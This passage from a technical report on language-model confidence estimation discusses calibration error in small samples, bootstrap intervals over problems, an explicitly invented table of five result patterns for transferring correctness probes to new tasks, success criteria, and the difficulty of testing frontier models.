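Chance alone also creates gaps between scores and accuracy, which inflate ECE in small samples. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a measured ECE of about 0.07 on 200 outputs, 0.05 on 400 and 0.02 on 2,000. An ECE of 0.05 on 400 outputs is therefore not evidence of poor calibration.

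These figures assume that the outputs are independent, but ten programs for the same problem are not. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, 400 programs for 40 problems estimate the model's accuracy only as precisely as 73 independent ones would. To account for this, Campos and colleagues drew whole problems at random with replacement, kept all the programs for each one, recomputed the AUROCs, and repeated this 2,000 times. The same draws can also give an interval for the difference between two predictors. This interval is usually narrower than the separate intervals suggest, because both predictors are tested on the same easy and hard problems.

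For a probe, it is also worth repeating the training with about five random seeds, especially for distant tasks.

### Five patterns of results

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose the model gets 75% of short questions right, and a probe has an AUROC of 0.82 on them. When its threshold is set so that 95% of accepted answers are right, the probe accepts a third of all answers. On each target task, half the model's outputs are right. Cells with two numbers show the values before and after recalibration.

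| Pattern | AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, retrained | AUROC, sequence probability | Accuracy above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking holds, probabilities are off | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 86% |
| Ranking falls, retraining restores it | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Retraining fails too | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 55% |
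| Ranking holds only between problems | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 94% |
| Probe ties with sequence probability | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 93% |

**The ranking holds, but the probabilities are off.** The fall in the base rate from 75% to 50% is enough to explain this, since the base-rate correction given earlier turns 95% into 86%. The predictor can be deployed once it has been recalibrated and given a new threshold. But the new threshold may accept far fewer outputs, which the ECE of 0.05 doesn't show. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a threshold that restores 95% accuracy accepts only about 6% of outputs, and confirming it would take about 1,000 marked outputs. A user for whom 86% accuracy is enough is better off keeping the old threshold, which accepts about a quarter of outputs.

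**Ranking falls but recovers with retraining.** The hidden states contain the needed information, but the original probe relied on a shortcut or on a direction that changed with the task. Recalibration makes this failure harder to see because it lowers the ECE to 0.06, while the Brier score only improves to 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. The original probe should not be deployed on this task. The retrained probe can be deployed once it has its own calibration and threshold. Until then, sequence probability is probably the better choice.

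**Retraining fails too.** The tester should first have people check the labels, because a probe trained on random labels would also fail. The tester should then try more training examples and other layers before concluding that the hidden states lack the information. If nothing helps, no version of this probe should be deployed on the task, and users will have to rely on running tests, searching for evidence or checking by hand.

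**Ranking holds only between problems.** Like many of the code predictors described earlier, the probe mostly detects hard problems, and a difficulty label would probably work almost as well. Developers can use it to decide which problems to check or send to a stronger model, but not to choose among several attempts at the same problem. Its 94% accuracy also depends on the mix of problems and could fall sharply on a set of equally hard ones. Training it on pairs of right and wrong outputs for the same problem might help.

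**Probe ties with sequence probability.** The probe transferred, but training it brought no detectable benefit. The sensible choice is to deploy sequence probability, recalibrated on the same 200 outputs. Before dropping the probe, the tester can fit a simple predictor that uses both scores. If this predictor clearly outperforms sequence probability alone on new outputs, the probe adds useful information.

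### What would count as success

The tester should write down the criteria before scoring any target outputs. For a predictor to transfer without labels, it should meet all of these before any adjustment:

- Its AUROC is within 0.05 of the retrained predictor's, and the interval for its lead over the best baseline excludes zero.
- Its ECE is no larger than chance would produce in a sample of that size.
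- The outputs above the old threshold are about 95% accurate, with a lower bound of, say, 93%, and there are enough of them to be useful.

If the predictor initially meets only the AUROC criterion but meets the other two after recalibration and a new threshold, its ranking transfers but not its probabilities. That is good enough for many users, since they can get 200 outputs marked to make those adjustments. If the predictor is meant to choose among several outputs for the same problem, its within-problem AUROC must also be clearly above 0.5.

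These criteria apply to each task separately, because an average over the four could hide a complete failure on one of them. Good results on long text don't help a user who wants scores for code.

### Why frontier models need their own test

Almost all the trained predictors described so far were applied to models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and most of those had fewer than 15 billion. Their results can suggest what to look for in the strongest current models, but even a fitted calibration function may not carry over from one model to another. When Ma and colleagues fitted one to Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM8K and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same questions, ECE rose by 0.458, to about 0.62.

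Outsiders can't run the whole protocol on a closed model, because a probe needs hidden states that only the model's owner can read. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) defers work on closed frontier models until researchers have that access. Outsiders can still test stated confidence, agreement between samples, or a second model that reads the outputs, but success with one of these isn't evidence that a probe would work.

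Strong models also make fewer errors on standard tasks. If a model is right 98% of the time, the tester needs about 10,000 outputs to find 200 wrong ones. Harder problems would produce errors faster, but the short questions would then have to be harder too, to keep difficulty matched across tasks. Marking also becomes a problem once the model can write proofs or programs that the marker can't reliably check. Unit tests and formal proof checkers help, but marking long factual text still depends on search and human judgement.

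Further training can change a model's calibration, as the earlier before-and-after comparisons showed. Each new version of a model therefore needs at least step 4 repeated on newly marked outputs, even if its name has barely changed.
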